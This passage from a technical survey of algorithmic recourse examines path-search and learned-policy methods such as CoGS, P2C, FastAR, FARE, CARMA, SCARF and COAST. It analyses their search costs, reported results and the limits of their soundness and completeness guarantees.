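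This happens if the search tries buying the car first and then saving. It reaches Stuck, finds no way forward, and backtracks to the state with the car and 40,000 in the bank. No other action is possible there, so it returns to Start. It then saves, which leads to Saved, and tries buying the car from there. Stuck is no longer on the list, so the search enters it and checks for a way forward again.

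Many search programs avoid this with a closed list, a permanent record of every state that they have finished exploring. A closed list would have blocked the second visit to Stuck. John's case is so small that the repeated work hardly matters, but it grows quickly. Suppose a person has $n$ features, each of which can change once and in any order, and no combination of changes leads to a goal. There are $2^n$ states, and a search with a closed list enters each of them once. CoGS works through every order in which the person could make the changes, so it enters a state

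$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

times in total. With six features, that is 1,957 entries for 64 states. With ten features, it is nearly ten million entries for 1,024 states.

This search uses little memory, since it stores only the current path. It still ends, because there are only finitely many paths without a repeated state. The actual program probably behaves like the pseudo-code, because it relies on the built-in backtracking of s(CASP), and a logic program normally undoes any additions to its lists when it backtracks.

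A closed list would not lose any solutions as long as paths can be of any length. Some states look like dead ends only because every exit leads to a state earlier on the path, but the search will return to that earlier state and try its other exits. With a limit on length, a simple closed list can miss a solution. Suppose an unemployed applicant needs a full-time job and a certificate, and the limit is two actions. She can move into full-time work directly or through a part-time job. If the search tries the part-time route first, it reaches full-time work with no actions left and closes that state. When it later gets there in one action, the closed list stops it from going on to the certificate. To avoid this, the list would have to record how many actions the search had left at each state.

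### Raising the path length from one

CoGS uses such a limit, although the pseudo-code does not show it. The search first looks for solutions with a path length of one, meaning a single change, then raises the limit by one at a time until it finds a solution. *P2C* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CoGS, counts only direct actions towards the limit, not their consequences.

For John, a limit of one direct action is too low. Saving alone leaves his score at 599, the car does not help, and repaying alone leaves his balance at 40,000. With a limit of two, the search finds that saving and repaying together are enough.

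Restarting the search at each limit usually repeats little work, because most of the effort goes into the longest paths. The limit also reduces the work repeated as a result of not recording dead ends. In the example with six features, a search limited to two changes enters 22 states a total of 37 times, whereas a search without a limit enters 64 states a total of 1,957 times.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe the results as minimal. If the search at each limit is exhaustive, the results use the fewest possible actions, but they may not take the least effort. Two years at college could count as one action, while asking for a smaller loan and closing a credit card would count as two. The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop raising the limit. Otherwise, if someone has no route to approval, the program would search forever for longer paths.

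### Numbers as ranges

There are too many combinations of John's feature values to check one at a time. CoGS can search ranges of values instead, because the rules mention only a few thresholds. For example, balances of 60,000 and 900,000 satisfy exactly the same rules, so s(CASP) can keep the condition "at least 60,000" throughout the search without choosing a number. Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) explain that the program treats a numeric range as a single value.

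In the original example, without the car, only three conditions matter: whether John has any debt, whether his balance is at least 60,000 and whether his score is at least 600. The two-way causal rule allows four of the eight possible combinations, and one of those four is the goal.

A path that ends in ranges represents a set of counterfactuals, and John can choose any balance within his range. But the ranges don't show how far a person has to go. Someone with 59,000 dollars and someone with 1,000 are in the same range, and each needs one direct action to leave it. To calculate costs, *P2C* therefore has to use individual numbers. For each feature, it keeps the values in the range that are closest to the person's own, combines them across features, and picks the nearest combinations.

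Categories with many values remain a problem, since a category has no thresholds. *P2C* merges the values that no rule mentions. If a rule asks only whether someone is married, "unmarried" and "separated" become one placeholder. Dasgupta had proposed this in February 2025 as a remedy for long computing times. It reduced both the number of states and the average time to find a counterfactual:

| Dataset | States before | States after | Time before (ms) | Time after (ms) |
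|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11,225,088 | 6,414,336 | 185.5 | 107.6 |
| German credit | 13,200 | 2,640 | 262.3 | 74.1 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 432 | 1.96 | 1.88 |

On the Adult dataset, search time fell in proportion to the number of states. On the cars data it barely changed, but the search already took just two milliseconds. Merging values doesn't affect the decision, because the merged values satisfy the same rules, but it could make the advice less reliable, because some of those values may be much harder for a person to reach than others.

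### Three published paths

The 2024 paper prints one path for each of three datasets, with the time that CoGS took to find it:

| Dataset | Direct action | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | property changes from real estate to "car or other" | 3.2 |
| Cars | maintenance cost changes from low to medium | 1.2 |
| Adult | relationship changes from "unmarried" to "husband" | 1.1 |

These are single cases, so they show that the program can finish within a few seconds but not how long it usually takes. The supplement also lists the rules behind the three paths, so readers can check the paths.

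The path for the German dataset leads from a good credit rating to a bad one. Good ratings greatly outnumber bad ones in that dataset, and the learned rules describe what makes a rating good, so Dasgupta and colleagues treated "good" as the undesired outcome. The customer in the example owns real estate and wants to borrow 500 marks for seven months. Under the learned rules, his rating is good unless his property is "car or other" and he borrows no more than 1,345 marks. When he swaps his real estate for a car, he meets both conditions and his rating becomes bad. The path is correct and tests the search, but it is not one a customer would want to follow. In the 2025 paper, the German paths lead from bad to good.

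The path for the car does not fit the printed rules. They reject a car if it seats only two people, has low safety, or combines a high or very high price with high enough maintenance costs. The car in the example seats four, has medium safety and a medium price, and is cheap to maintain, so no rule rejects it and `find_path` should have returned it unchanged. The example and the rules may come from different runs of the program.

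In the Adult path, the man who becomes a husband also ends with a higher capital gain, which no action explains. He doesn't need the increase under the printed rules. An unmarried person is a low earner if their capital gain is at most 6,849 dollars, but for a married person with little education the limit is 5,013. With a gain of 6,000 dollars, he moves into the higher income group as soon as he marries.

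His starting state is a bigger problem. One of the learned causal rules makes every man over 27 a husband, so an unmarried man of 28 already breaks it. Read literally, the rule makes his starting state causally inconsistent, and `drop_inconsistent` would delete it from the path. The researchers also wrote a rule by hand that makes every woman a wife. They presumably meant both rules as conditions for who may become a husband or wife. But under the formal definition, a state is consistent only if it satisfies the rules, and a rule about what is permitted has to be written differently from a rule about what must follow.

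### How the time grows

The 2024 paper also reports 112 sets of counterfactuals for Adult, 240 for German credit and 78 for cars. Dasgupta and colleagues got these figures by applying the goal test to every possible state, so they are the sizes of the three goal sets, with each range counted as one value, and not numbers of paths. Any one person may be able to reach only a few of these states. For example, the goal set for Adult covers both sexes and all ages.

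For the 2025 paper, they kept the features fixed and varied how many values the categorical ones could take. The table gives the average time to find a path, with the spread:

| Dataset | Average values per feature | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 1.29 ± 0.43 |
| Adult | 2.67 | 4.34 ± 3.60 |
| German credit | 2.2 | 8.98 ± 6.26 |
| German credit | 2.6 | 27.82 ± 21.72 |
| Cars | 2 | 1.29 ± 0.43 |
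| Cars | 3 | 15.49 ± 7.72 |

Adding one value per feature made the search on the cars data twelve times slower. If that test used the same four features as the 2024 paper, the number of states grew only about fivefold, from 16 to 81. Search time would grow faster than the number of states if the search kept re-entering dead ends, but two measurements per dataset are too few to establish the cause. The first rows for Adult and cars are identical, including the spread, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

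Run times also vary widely. On German credit, the spreads are more than two thirds of the average, so some people wait much longer than others for an answer. Half a minute would be acceptable for a bank that calculates one customer's options overnight. But datasets with dozens of features, each with many categories, could take too long without a better search.

### From C3G to P2C

The path search grew out of C3G, a method first released in February 2024. C3G finds an acceptable state that satisfies the causal rules and lists the features that have to change, but it doesn't produce a path to that state. *CFGs* introduced the path search in May 2024, and CoGS followed in July with almost the same pseudo-code. *Causally Constrained Counterfactual Generation using ASP*, a workshop paper from that October by Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues (2024), still describes a step-by-step path as future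 work and refers to CoGS for it.

The time C3G takes to find a counterfactual depends heavily on the rules it uses. The workshop paper compares rules from FOLD-SE with rules from an older learning algorithm, RIPPER. On the Adult data, finding a counterfactual took 0.3 seconds with FOLD-SE's rules, which use six features, and 2.9 seconds with RIPPER's, which use twelve. But on the cars data, it was ten times faster with RIPPER's rules even though they used more features, so the number of features doesn't fully explain the difference.

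*P2C*, from August 2025, appears to be the latest version of the path search. CoGS stops at the first goal state it finds, regardless of the cost to the person. *P2C* first compares the candidate states and picks the one with the lowest cost, then searches for a path to it. It uses the same cost rule as MC3G, under which changes that follow from causal rules add no cost. This is better for the applicant, but it loses one advantage of a step-by-step search, which can find a solution without examining every alternative.

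Dasgupta and colleagues also argue in *P2C* that rules can express something that causal graphs without loops cannot. Low credit scores can lead to high debt, and high debt can lower a credit score further. In answer set programming one can write both rules:

```
low_credit_score :- high_debt.
high_debt :- low_credit_score.
```

The program accepts this pair of rules, but they cannot represent the described cycle, in which debt and credit score make each other worse month after month, because each statement can only be true or false. The rules alone establish neither statement, since each is supported only by the other. If another fact establishes that John has a high debt, his low score follows, but nothing more does.

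The last experiment in *P2C* compares its paths with those of a standard planner, a general program for finding sequences of actions. The planner searched for paths to target states supplied by other recourse methods. On the Adult and German credit data, the planner's paths contained illegal actions, such as setting a credit score directly, while *P2C*'s did not. On the cars data, which have no causal rules, both produced only legal actions. Because the planner had no causal knowledge, the result shows that a planner needs such knowledge, but it doesn't show that *P2C*'s search is needed. A modeller could build the knowledge into a standard planner by giving it John's real options, with the higher score as an effect of repaying the debt.

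## Searching by optimisation, planning and learned policies

A planner that knew John's real options would still have to choose among a great many plans. Majumdar and Valera (2024), in *CARMA*, split the problem into two choices: which features to act on, and what values to give them. Each extra actionable feature doubles the number of possible sets, and choosing an order multiplies the possibilities again. Suppose that each feature has five possible new values and changes at most once:

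| Actionable features | Sets of features | Sets with values | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1,295 | 18,320 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 60,466,175 | about 43 trillion |

CoGS examines possible plans one at a time. Naumann and Ntoutsi's genetic search samples them, but it has to run a new search for each person. Other methods rule out large groups of plans at once, or train a model that can then be used for everyone.

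### Plans and policies

Many of these methods describe recourse as a Markov decision process. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state, rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The total reward from time $t$ onwards, called the return, is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i.$$

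If $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. In recourse, each action usually has a cost, and reaching the goal set brings a large reward. The causal model belongs in the transition function, so when the loan applicant gets her raise, the transition should increase her savings as well as her salary.

A plan is a fixed list of actions, while a policy gives an action for every state. If outcomes are certain, following a policy from one starting point always produces the same list. But suppose the applicant asks for a raise of 10,000 dollars and has an even chance of getting it. The raise is enough for her to qualify, but if she doesn't get it, she has to deposit 5,000 dollars. Any fixed plan that is sure to work must include the deposit. With a policy, she can make the deposit only if her employer refuses, so on average she deposits 2,500 dollars.

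For this to work, the state has to record that she has already asked. If it contains only her salary and balance, a refusal leaves the state unchanged, and the policy gives her the same advice again. *SafeAR*, by Wu, Sharma and colleagues, proposes risk-aware policies, which also aim to take account of how badly things might go.

Uncertain outcomes can also make it sensible to return to an earlier state. For example, an applicant whose employer turned her down this spring may do well to ask again next year. When outcomes are certain and every action has a positive cost, the lowest-cost path never visits a state twice, because removing the loop would lower the total cost.

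### One policy for a whole population

Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, train a single policy on a population and then apply it to each refused person without a new search. The method is "amortized" because the computation used for training is spread across everyone who later uses the policy.

In FastAR, a state is the person's full list of features, and each action changes one actionable feature. If an action would break a rule, for example by lowering someone's age, the state stays the same. Otherwise the transition makes the change and recomputes the feature's children from their structural equations, which can include chance. In one example, going up a level of education has a 50 percent probability of moving a person into the next age group. The printed procedure updates only direct children, so the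 effects would not carry through to those children's own children.

The policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error. It receives a reward of 100 when the person reaches an accepted state. Before that, the reward for each step is the decision model's predicted probability of acceptance, minus a penalty for the size of the change and for moving away from real people in the data.

FastAR allows repeated states, but its rewards discourage them. A refused person's probability of acceptance is below one half, so a wasted step earns less than half a point. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, delaying the final reward by that step reduces it by about one point. The method also stops after 50 actions.

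The table gives the results from 2021. The greedy method always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

| Dataset | People | Accepted, FastAR (%) | Accepted, greedy (%) | Features changed, FastAR | Seconds per person, FastAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 257 | 97.3 | 49.8 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| Adult | 7,229 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Credit default | 5,363 | 99.9 | 65.1 | 1.01 | 0.051 |

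Looking ahead clearly helped on two of the datasets. FastAR was also far faster than MACE, an earlier solver that took 38 seconds per person on the German data with a logistic regression and 101 seconds with a random forest. However, MACE found a recommendation for everyone, and the FastAR times exclude training time.

These experiments provide much weaker evidence about causal effects. The only causal link they included was that more education means a higher age, and the German data did not include even that. On Adult, the policy changed one numerical feature per person and almost never changed a categorical feature such as education, so the link rarely applied. FastAR's recommendations all respected the causal constraints because the transition function guaranteed it. The method produces sequences, but so few features changed that the experiments barely tested the order of changes.

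### Writing a recommendation as a program

FARE, a method from 2023, treats a recommendation as a short computer program. Each instruction pairs a function with an argument, such as "change income" with 500, and the last instruction is always "stop". Experts write the library of functions and leave out any that would change a protected feature such as age or sex. Functions can have preconditions.

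The causal graph affects FARE's costs, much as the discounts do in Naumann and Ntoutsi's method. In one illustration, the same actions cost 15 in one order and 28 in another. But each action changes only one feature of the state. If the loan applicant got a raise, FARE could lower the cost of saving but would not increase her balance. The decision model would then evaluate a salary of 85,000 with an unchanged balance, which is the mistake causal recourse was meant to correct.

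To find a program, FARE uses Monte Carlo tree search. This builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, and repeatedly follows the most promising branches. At each node it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a) + e^{-(\text{cost} + \text{count})}.$$

$Q$ estimates the reward from that action, and $U$ is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried. The last term favours low-cost actions and penalises functions that the program has already used, which discourages loops. The experiments also limited the search to a depth of seven.

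A neural network guides the search. The search improves on the network's suggestions, and the network is then trained to imitate the improved choices, so the next search starts from better suggestions. A program of $T$ actions earns a reward of $\lambda^T$ if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If $\lambda$ were 0.9, a success in two steps would earn 0.81 and a success in five would earn 0.59. The reward depends on the number of steps but not on the effort they take, so effort affects the result only through the last term of the formula.

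FARE's developers used 100 test cases to compare it with the genetic search of Naumann and Ntoutsi on German credit, Adult and two artificial datasets that required longer plans. Once trained, FARE took less than a second per person, while the genetic search took about 693 seconds. FARE could find plans of up to five actions, but the genetic search rarely found any with more than two. FARE's plans cost more on average, partly because it also solved harder cases. The cost gap shrank when the comparison covered only people for whom every method succeeded. Without the tree search, the network learned nothing useful in the same number of training rounds.

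A simpler version replaces the trained network with a flowchart. At each point a small decision tree picks the next action and gives a reason the applicant can read, such as an income above 5,000 and a bachelor's degree. Applicants can use the flowchart without access to the bank's model. It produced successful plans for 94 percent of people in the German data but only 66 percent in the Adult data. The reasons were also longer on Adult, averaging 6.5 conditions compared with about three elsewhere.

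### The best alternative sequence

FastAR and FARE find plans quickly but cannot show that no better plan exists. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) presents a method that can show this for a slightly different problem. For example, a clinician who has treated a patient over several days may want to know which few decisions, if changed, would have led to the best outcome.

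The patient's readings at each step follow from the previous readings, the treatment and a noise term:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

They assume that for given readings and treatment, each noise value leads to a different result. The records then determine every $u_t$ exactly. This is abduction again, once per time step. With the noise terms fixed, any other sequence of treatments leads to one definite sequence of readings. The task is to choose treatments $a'_0, \dots, a'_{T-1}$ that solve

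$$\max \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s'_t, a'_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \leq k,$$

where $R$ is the reward and at most $k$ treatments may differ from the real ones.

#### Why the problem is hard

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve every case of it in polynomial time, the same would be possible for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such an algorithm. Their proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

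In a simplified version of the problem, each action either adds the next number in a list to a running total or subtracts it, and the final reward is highest when the total is zero. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, adding the 3 and one of the 2s and subtracting the rest gives zero. Anyone who can always find the best sequence can therefore also solve the partition problem.

Finding the best sequence of actions is easier when the number of states is limited, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for this case. Many sequences pass through the same state, so an algorithm needs to work out the best continuation from that state only once. When readings can take any value, nearly every sequence leads to a different state, so the algorithm can reuse little of its work.

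#### A* search with bounds

The method uses A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a queue of sequences of actions. For each sequence, it adds the reward so far to an estimate of the best reward still to come, and it extends the sequence with the highest sum. If the estimates never fall below the true values and satisfy a condition called consistency, the first complete sequence that A* takes from the queue is the best one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that their estimates meet both conditions.

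Each queue entry contains the patient's readings, the number of treatments changed so far and the time. The time increases at every step, so no entry can repeat, although the readings may return to earlier values. Every entry follows from the transition equation and the recorded noise, so it is reachable under the model.

The estimates rely on an assumption about smoothness. If two patients have similar readings, the same treatment and the same noise, their next readings must also be similar. More exactly, their distance can grow by at most a factor $K_t$ at step $t$. If the reward changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the best remaining reward changes by at most $L_t$ per unit, where

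$$L_{T-1} = C, \qquad L_t = C + K_t L_{t+1}.$$

The method first calculates upper bounds for a set of reference states. The bound for any other state is a reference state's bound plus $L_t$ times the distance between the two states.

Here is one step with invented numbers. The reward is minus the patient's severity score, so totals closer to zero are better. Two unfinished sequences are in the queue, and $L_t$ is 2.

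| | Fluids early | Fluids late |
|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −20 | −18 |
| Bound at the reference state | −15 | −19 |
| Distance from the reference state | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bound on the remaining reward | −15 + 2 × 0.5 = −14 | −19 + 2 × 1 = −17 |
| Bound on the total | −34 | −35 |

A* extends "fluids early", even though "fluids late" has the higher total so far. If the best completion of "fluids early" totals −34.6, the search stops without trying any completion of "fluids late", because none can do better than −35. If that best completion totalled −36, A* would go back and extend "fluids late". The published method does this calculation one step ahead, computing a bound for the state that each available treatment would lead to, adding the current reward and keeping the highest result.

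The bounds are loosest early in the sequence. If $C$ and every $K_t$ equal 1, $L_t$ is 1 at the last of 12 steps and 12 at the first. To keep the distances small, the method takes its reference states from the patient's real record and from thousands of randomly altered treatment sequences. In the worst case, A* still has to search the whole space.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on records of 15,992 patients with sepsis. Treatment came in four-hour steps, with 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. For 12 steps and at most three changes, the number of possible sequences is

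$$\sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{12}{j} 24^j = 3{,}079{,}585.$$

The search took about as much work as checking 7,355 action sequences. The median improvement in total severity was only 5 percent, but for 176 patients the method found a sequence that was at least 15 percent better under the model. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that most treatment was close to optimal. This conclusion covers only sequences close to the real one, and it assumes that no hidden factor affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. They recommend that experts review the unusual cases.

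This method would need some changes to be used for recourse. The noise terms are known only because the steps have already happened, but an applicant planning the next year hasn't taken her steps yet. Planning for her would mean assuming her future noise terms or looking for a plan that does well across many possible values. The reward would also have to be something like the bank's score, because a reward for acceptance alone jumps at the threshold and violates the smoothness assumption.

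### Training networks to propose interventions

CARMA returns to the minimal-intervention problem of Karimi and colleagues, in which a person makes a set of changes in no particular order. Majumdar and Valera note that solving each case from scratch repeats a lot of work, because every applicant faces the same decision model and causal structure. Their method, like the later iCARMA, instead trains one network to pick which features to change and another to pick how much to change each one.

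The modeller supplies a causal graph but not the equations. A separate model, trained beforehand on the graph and the data, approximates both abduction and prediction. For this model, Majumdar and Valera concentrate on a causal normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns features into noise terms and back. It is accurate if the graph has no loops, no hidden cause affects two features, and the true equations are smooth and invertible.

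Training needs no examples of ideal recommendations. The networks propose an intervention, the flow computes the resulting features, and the decision model evaluates them. Training then adjusts the networks using the cost and the decision. This requires a decision model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which excludes an ordinary decision tree. The choice of whether to act on a feature is also yes-or-no, so it cannot be adjusted gradually. CARMA uses a common workaround, making a definite choice when computing the result and substituting a smooth approximation when calculating the adjustment.

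Majumdar and Valera report that CARMA came close to a search with perfect causal knowledge and took very little time. It can also include preferences that a whole population shares, such as avoiding changes that take years. iCARMA, the pair of networks tested in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, adapts this approach to personal limits. In those tests, many of its recommendations led to implausible states when people could change few features, so its quick recommendations still need checking.

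Newer methods of this kind focus on typical profiles. *From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) trains a generator to balance a small change, a realistic profile and a favourable decision. *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) looks for profiles that are likely among accepted people and similar to the applicant's own. A particular person may still be unable to reach such a profile.

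### Repeated decisions

A person may apply for credit many times, and each decision can affect her finances before she applies again. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (2026) presents SCARF, which recommends actions over a fixed number of decisions by the same model. Its main purpose is to reduce inequality between groups.

SCARF uses two simulators. One computes how an intervention affects a person's other features, using a causal graph if the modeller has one. The other predicts her features at the next step, given the latest decision. A third network takes her starting features $x_0$ and generates the sequence of interventions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$. Because this network receives only the starting features, the plan is fixed, and the remaining advice would not change if the bank unexpectedly refused her at the second step.

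SCARF's training penalises unfavourable decisions, differences between groups' acceptance rates at each step, and differences between groups' features over time. A single budget covers everyone and all the steps. SCARF does not check for repeated states, but every plan has a fixed length.

The researchers also prove that spreading effort over time gives at least as much total benefit as saving it all for the last step. For example, if $\delta$ units of effort give a benefit of $\sqrt{\delta}$, four units at the last step give a benefit of 2, while one unit at each of four steps gives a total of 4. The proof assumes that each extra unit helps no more than the one before. This assumption fails for a certificate that takes four units of effort and is worthless until it is complete. The proof also assumes that features stay the same when nobody intervenes, although they drift over time in the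 paper's simulations.

The experiments used an artificial dataset and one based on credit records from Taiwan. The Taiwanese data supplied three financial features for the first step, and rules written by the researchers generated the later steps. SCARF produced smaller long-term differences between groups than most of the other methods. On the artificial data, its short-term differences started higher than those of a classifier trained for equal acceptance rates, but ended close to them. Larger budgets reduced both kinds of difference. Because these results describe groups in a simulation, they are weak evidence about whether any one applicant's plan would work.

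### Moving cells from one state to another

*Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, 2026) applies similar ideas to biology. Its method, COAST, looks for interventions that would make diseased cells resemble healthy ones, or young cells resemble mature ones. Here a state is a condition that many cells share, and the method compares averages instead of following a single cell.

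COAST learns a causal graph and equations from data on both states. It then estimates which equations differ between them, to narrow down the possible targets. Finally it chooses a list $\alpha$ of additive interventions that minimises

$$\|\dot{\bar{x}}^S - \bar{x}^T\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\dot{\bar{x}}^T - \bar{x}^T\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i |\alpha_i|.$$

$S$ is the starting state and $T$ is the target. Bars mark averages, and dots mark values after the intervention. The first term is the remaining distance to the target. The second penalises disturbance to cells already in the target state, which matters for a drug that would also reach healthy cells. The third favours small interventions on few variables. Users can restrict which variables may be changed, the range of each value and the relative size of each change.

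The resulting interventions are simultaneous, so they have no order and form no path that could loop. Song and colleagues solve the problem for many values of $\lambda$ and prioritise targets that keep appearing.

They measure success by the share of the original squared distance that the intervention removes. Squaring makes the scores look high. For example, an intervention that halves every gap scores 75 percent.

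In simulations with 100 variables and up to ten true targets, on average 95 to 100 percent of the targets COAST selected were correct. For a method that picked the variables with the biggest shifts, the figure was 24 to 60 percent, because variables downstream of a target also shift.

A harder test used melanoma cells in which scientists had disabled a single gene. COAST had to work out which of 36 genes it was, and it succeeded in all three cases:

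| Disabled gene | Distance removed, that gene alone (%) | Distance removed, best set (%) | Genes in best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTSD | 74.8 | 82.0 | 3 |
| TGFB1 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 2 |
| B2M | 27.7 | 65.7 | 4 |

Disabling one gene produced each target state, so a perfect causal model should reproduce almost the whole shift by changing that gene alone. The lower scores suggest that the learned model is incomplete, although the small number of altered cells (132 to 170 per case) may also have contributed. Larger sets of interventions score better, even though nobody had targeted the extra genes. Song and colleagues suggest that side effects of the gene editing or the averaging out of noise may explain this. In either case, a higher score does not show that the added interventions are right.

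In Song and colleagues' last test, COAST searched for ways to turn immature mouse brain cells into mature ones that produce myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. It mostly chose genes already linked to myelin. Simulated changes to the chosen genes affected related genes, while changes to random genes did not. However, several of the chosen genes code for parts of myelin itself, so raising their activity might make a cell look mature without making it so. Only a laboratory experiment could settle this. Song and colleagues name the quality of the learned causal model as a key limitation.

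### How the methods compare

| Method | Causal knowledge | Repeated states | Speed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAR (2021) | Rules or equations, optional | Discouraged by rewards; at most 50 actions | Under 0.1 seconds after training | Obeys the rules supplied |
| FARE (2023) | Hand-made graph, used for costs | Discouraged by a penalty; limited depth | Under a second after training | None on success or cost |
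| A* search (2023) | Equations and recorded noise | Impossible, because each entry includes the time | Usually a small part of the full search | Best sequence under the model |
| CARMA (2024) | Graph and data | Does not apply: no sequence | Almost instant after training | None for an individual |
| SCARF (2026) | Data over time; graph optional | Allowed; fixed number of steps | About an hour for each experiment | Stays within the budget |
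| COAST (2026) | Learned from data on both states | Does not apply: no sequence | New optimisation for each pair of states | None that the real system will respond as predicted |

The time per person for FastAR, FARE and CARMA does not include training, which the developer would have to repeat if the lender changed its decision model.

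## What a search result guarantees

The guarantees in that table are of different kinds, and so are the claims that researchers make for the path search. In *P2C*, Dasgupta and colleagues write that their paths are "guaranteed to contain only legal actions". In the first CoGS paper, Dasgupta and colleagues write that raising the path length one step at a time makes the results "both minimal and causally consistent". An applicant who hears that her plan is guaranteed probably expects to get the loan. The word could mean at least six things:

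1. The path obeys the supplied rules (soundness).
2. The algorithm finds a path whenever one exists (completeness).
3. No other path has fewer steps.
4. No other path has a lower cost.
5. The lender's actual decision model accepts the state at the end of the path.
6. A person who carries out the actions really arrives in that state.

Studying the algorithm alone can settle the first four. Acceptance depends on the lender's model, and arrival depends on how the applicant's circumstances actually affect one another. A plan is valid if both hold, but arrival isn't strictly necessary, because an applicant who misses the planned state may by chance reach another one that the lender accepts.

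### The soundness theorem

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that CoGS is sound. They define a solution as a list of states $s_0, \dots, s_m$ that meets five conditions, and show that every list that `find_path` returns meets them.

| Condition | Meaning | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0 = I$ | The path starts at the person's present state $I$ | `find_path` lists this state first, and it is consistent, so `drop_inconsistent` keeps it |
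| $s_m \in G$ | The path ends in the goal set | The loop stops only when the last state passes the goal test |
| $s_j \in S_C$ for every $j$ | Every state is causally consistent | `drop_inconsistent` deletes the others |
| $s_0, \dots, s_{m-1} \notin G$ | No earlier state is a goal | By induction |
| $s_{i+1} \in \delta(s_i)$ | Each state follows from the last by a permitted transition | By induction |

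The goal test is simply the definition of the goal set, so passing it is enough for the second condition.

Both inductions are on the length of the visited list. A list that contains only the starting state has no earlier states and no transitions, so there is nothing to check. For the fourth condition, the induction hypothesis is that no state before the last one is a goal. `find_path` calls `intervene` again only if the last state has also failed the goal test, so when `intervene` adds a new state, none of the states before it is a goal. `intervene` may also add inconsistent states on the way, but these cannot be goals because the goal set contains only consistent states.

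For the fifth condition, suppose each consistent state on the list is a permitted successor of the consistent state before it. `intervene` applies one action to the last consistent state, and `make_consistent` repairs the result if necessary. The definition of $\delta$ allows this, so the new state is also a permitted successor.

The published induction has a small gap because it assumes that every call to `intervene` makes the list longer, but a call that backtracks makes it shorter. In John's search, the third call removed the state in which he had bought the car. Induction on the number of calls instead of the length of the list fixes this. After backtracking, the remaining states are the beginning of a list that already met both conditions, and the beginning of such a list also meets them, so the theorem still holds.

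### What soundness leaves out

The theorem applies only when the algorithm returns a path. A program that always stopped with failure would also be sound.

The guarantee also depends on the rules being right. If a modeller wrote by mistake that clearing a debt raises a person's salary, CoGS would return paths that are sound under the rules but rely on the mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover people whose starting state breaks a causal rule, and there can be many of them. The learned rule that makes every man over 27 a husband has a reported precision of 71.3 percent, so about 29 percent of the men it applies to were not husbands. Other learned rules fit better, such as the rule that husbands and wives are married, which is 99.1 percent accurate, and a rule about employment in the German data, which is 95 percent accurate.

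Consistency holds only for the list that remains after `drop_inconsistent` removes the inconsistent states. For John, the deleted state meant at most a wait. The deletion does more harm when restoring consistency takes a second direct action, as with the two-way rule between a high salary and a high balance. An applicant who borrows from her family to reach a high balance also needs a raise to satisfy that rule. The search records the raise in the entry for the inconsistent state, and `drop_inconsistent` deletes that entry. The remaining path has two states and one recorded action, the deposit. She has to compare the two states feature by feature to find out that she also needs a raise.

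### Does the search always find a path?

The CoGS papers prove soundness but not completeness, although Dasgupta writes that the method "can generate all possible paths". Completeness does follow from the pseudo-code if there are finitely many states and actions and `pop` removes the entry it returns.

If some path leads from the starting state to a goal, the search will find a goal. Removing any loops from that path leaves a path without repeated states. Now consider any state $s$ that the search has entered, and suppose that a route without repeats from $s$ to a goal avoids every other state on the visited list. The next state on that route, $t$, is not on the list, so the search will eventually try the action that leads to $t$, unless it finds a goal first. Its exploration of other actions must end because there are only finitely many paths without repeats. Once the search enters $t$,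 the rest of the route still avoids every other state on the list, which now includes $s$. The same argument therefore applies at $t$ and at each later state until the search reaches a goal. It applies at the starting state because the list initially contains only that state.

To prove that no path exists, CoGS has to check every order in which the person could act, which can take too long to be practical. In the earlier example where each feature can change once, 15 features would require about 3.6 trillion entries, which would take 41 days at a million entries per second. If a lender stops the program after an hour and it has found no path, one may still exist.

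The limit on path length has a similar effect. A failure with a limit of three actions shows only that no path of three or fewer actions reaches the goal. The search can stop raising the limit once it reaches the number of states minus one, because a path that never repeats a state cannot have more actions than that. It can usually stop much sooner, after the first round in which the limit did not cut any path short, because a higher limit would find no new paths.

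Completeness is also relative to the rules. A farmer could get a warm plot uphill by building a greenhouse, but the rules exclude that option. So when CoGS fails to find a path, this shows at most that the model contains none.

A guarantee that the search always returns something is a separate property. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes it as an axiom called Success, which requires at least one explanation for every query, and proves that no method can satisfy certain combinations of its axioms. Success is a reasonable requirement for explanations but a poor one for recourse, because some people have no feasible action, and a method that must return one will give them bad advice.

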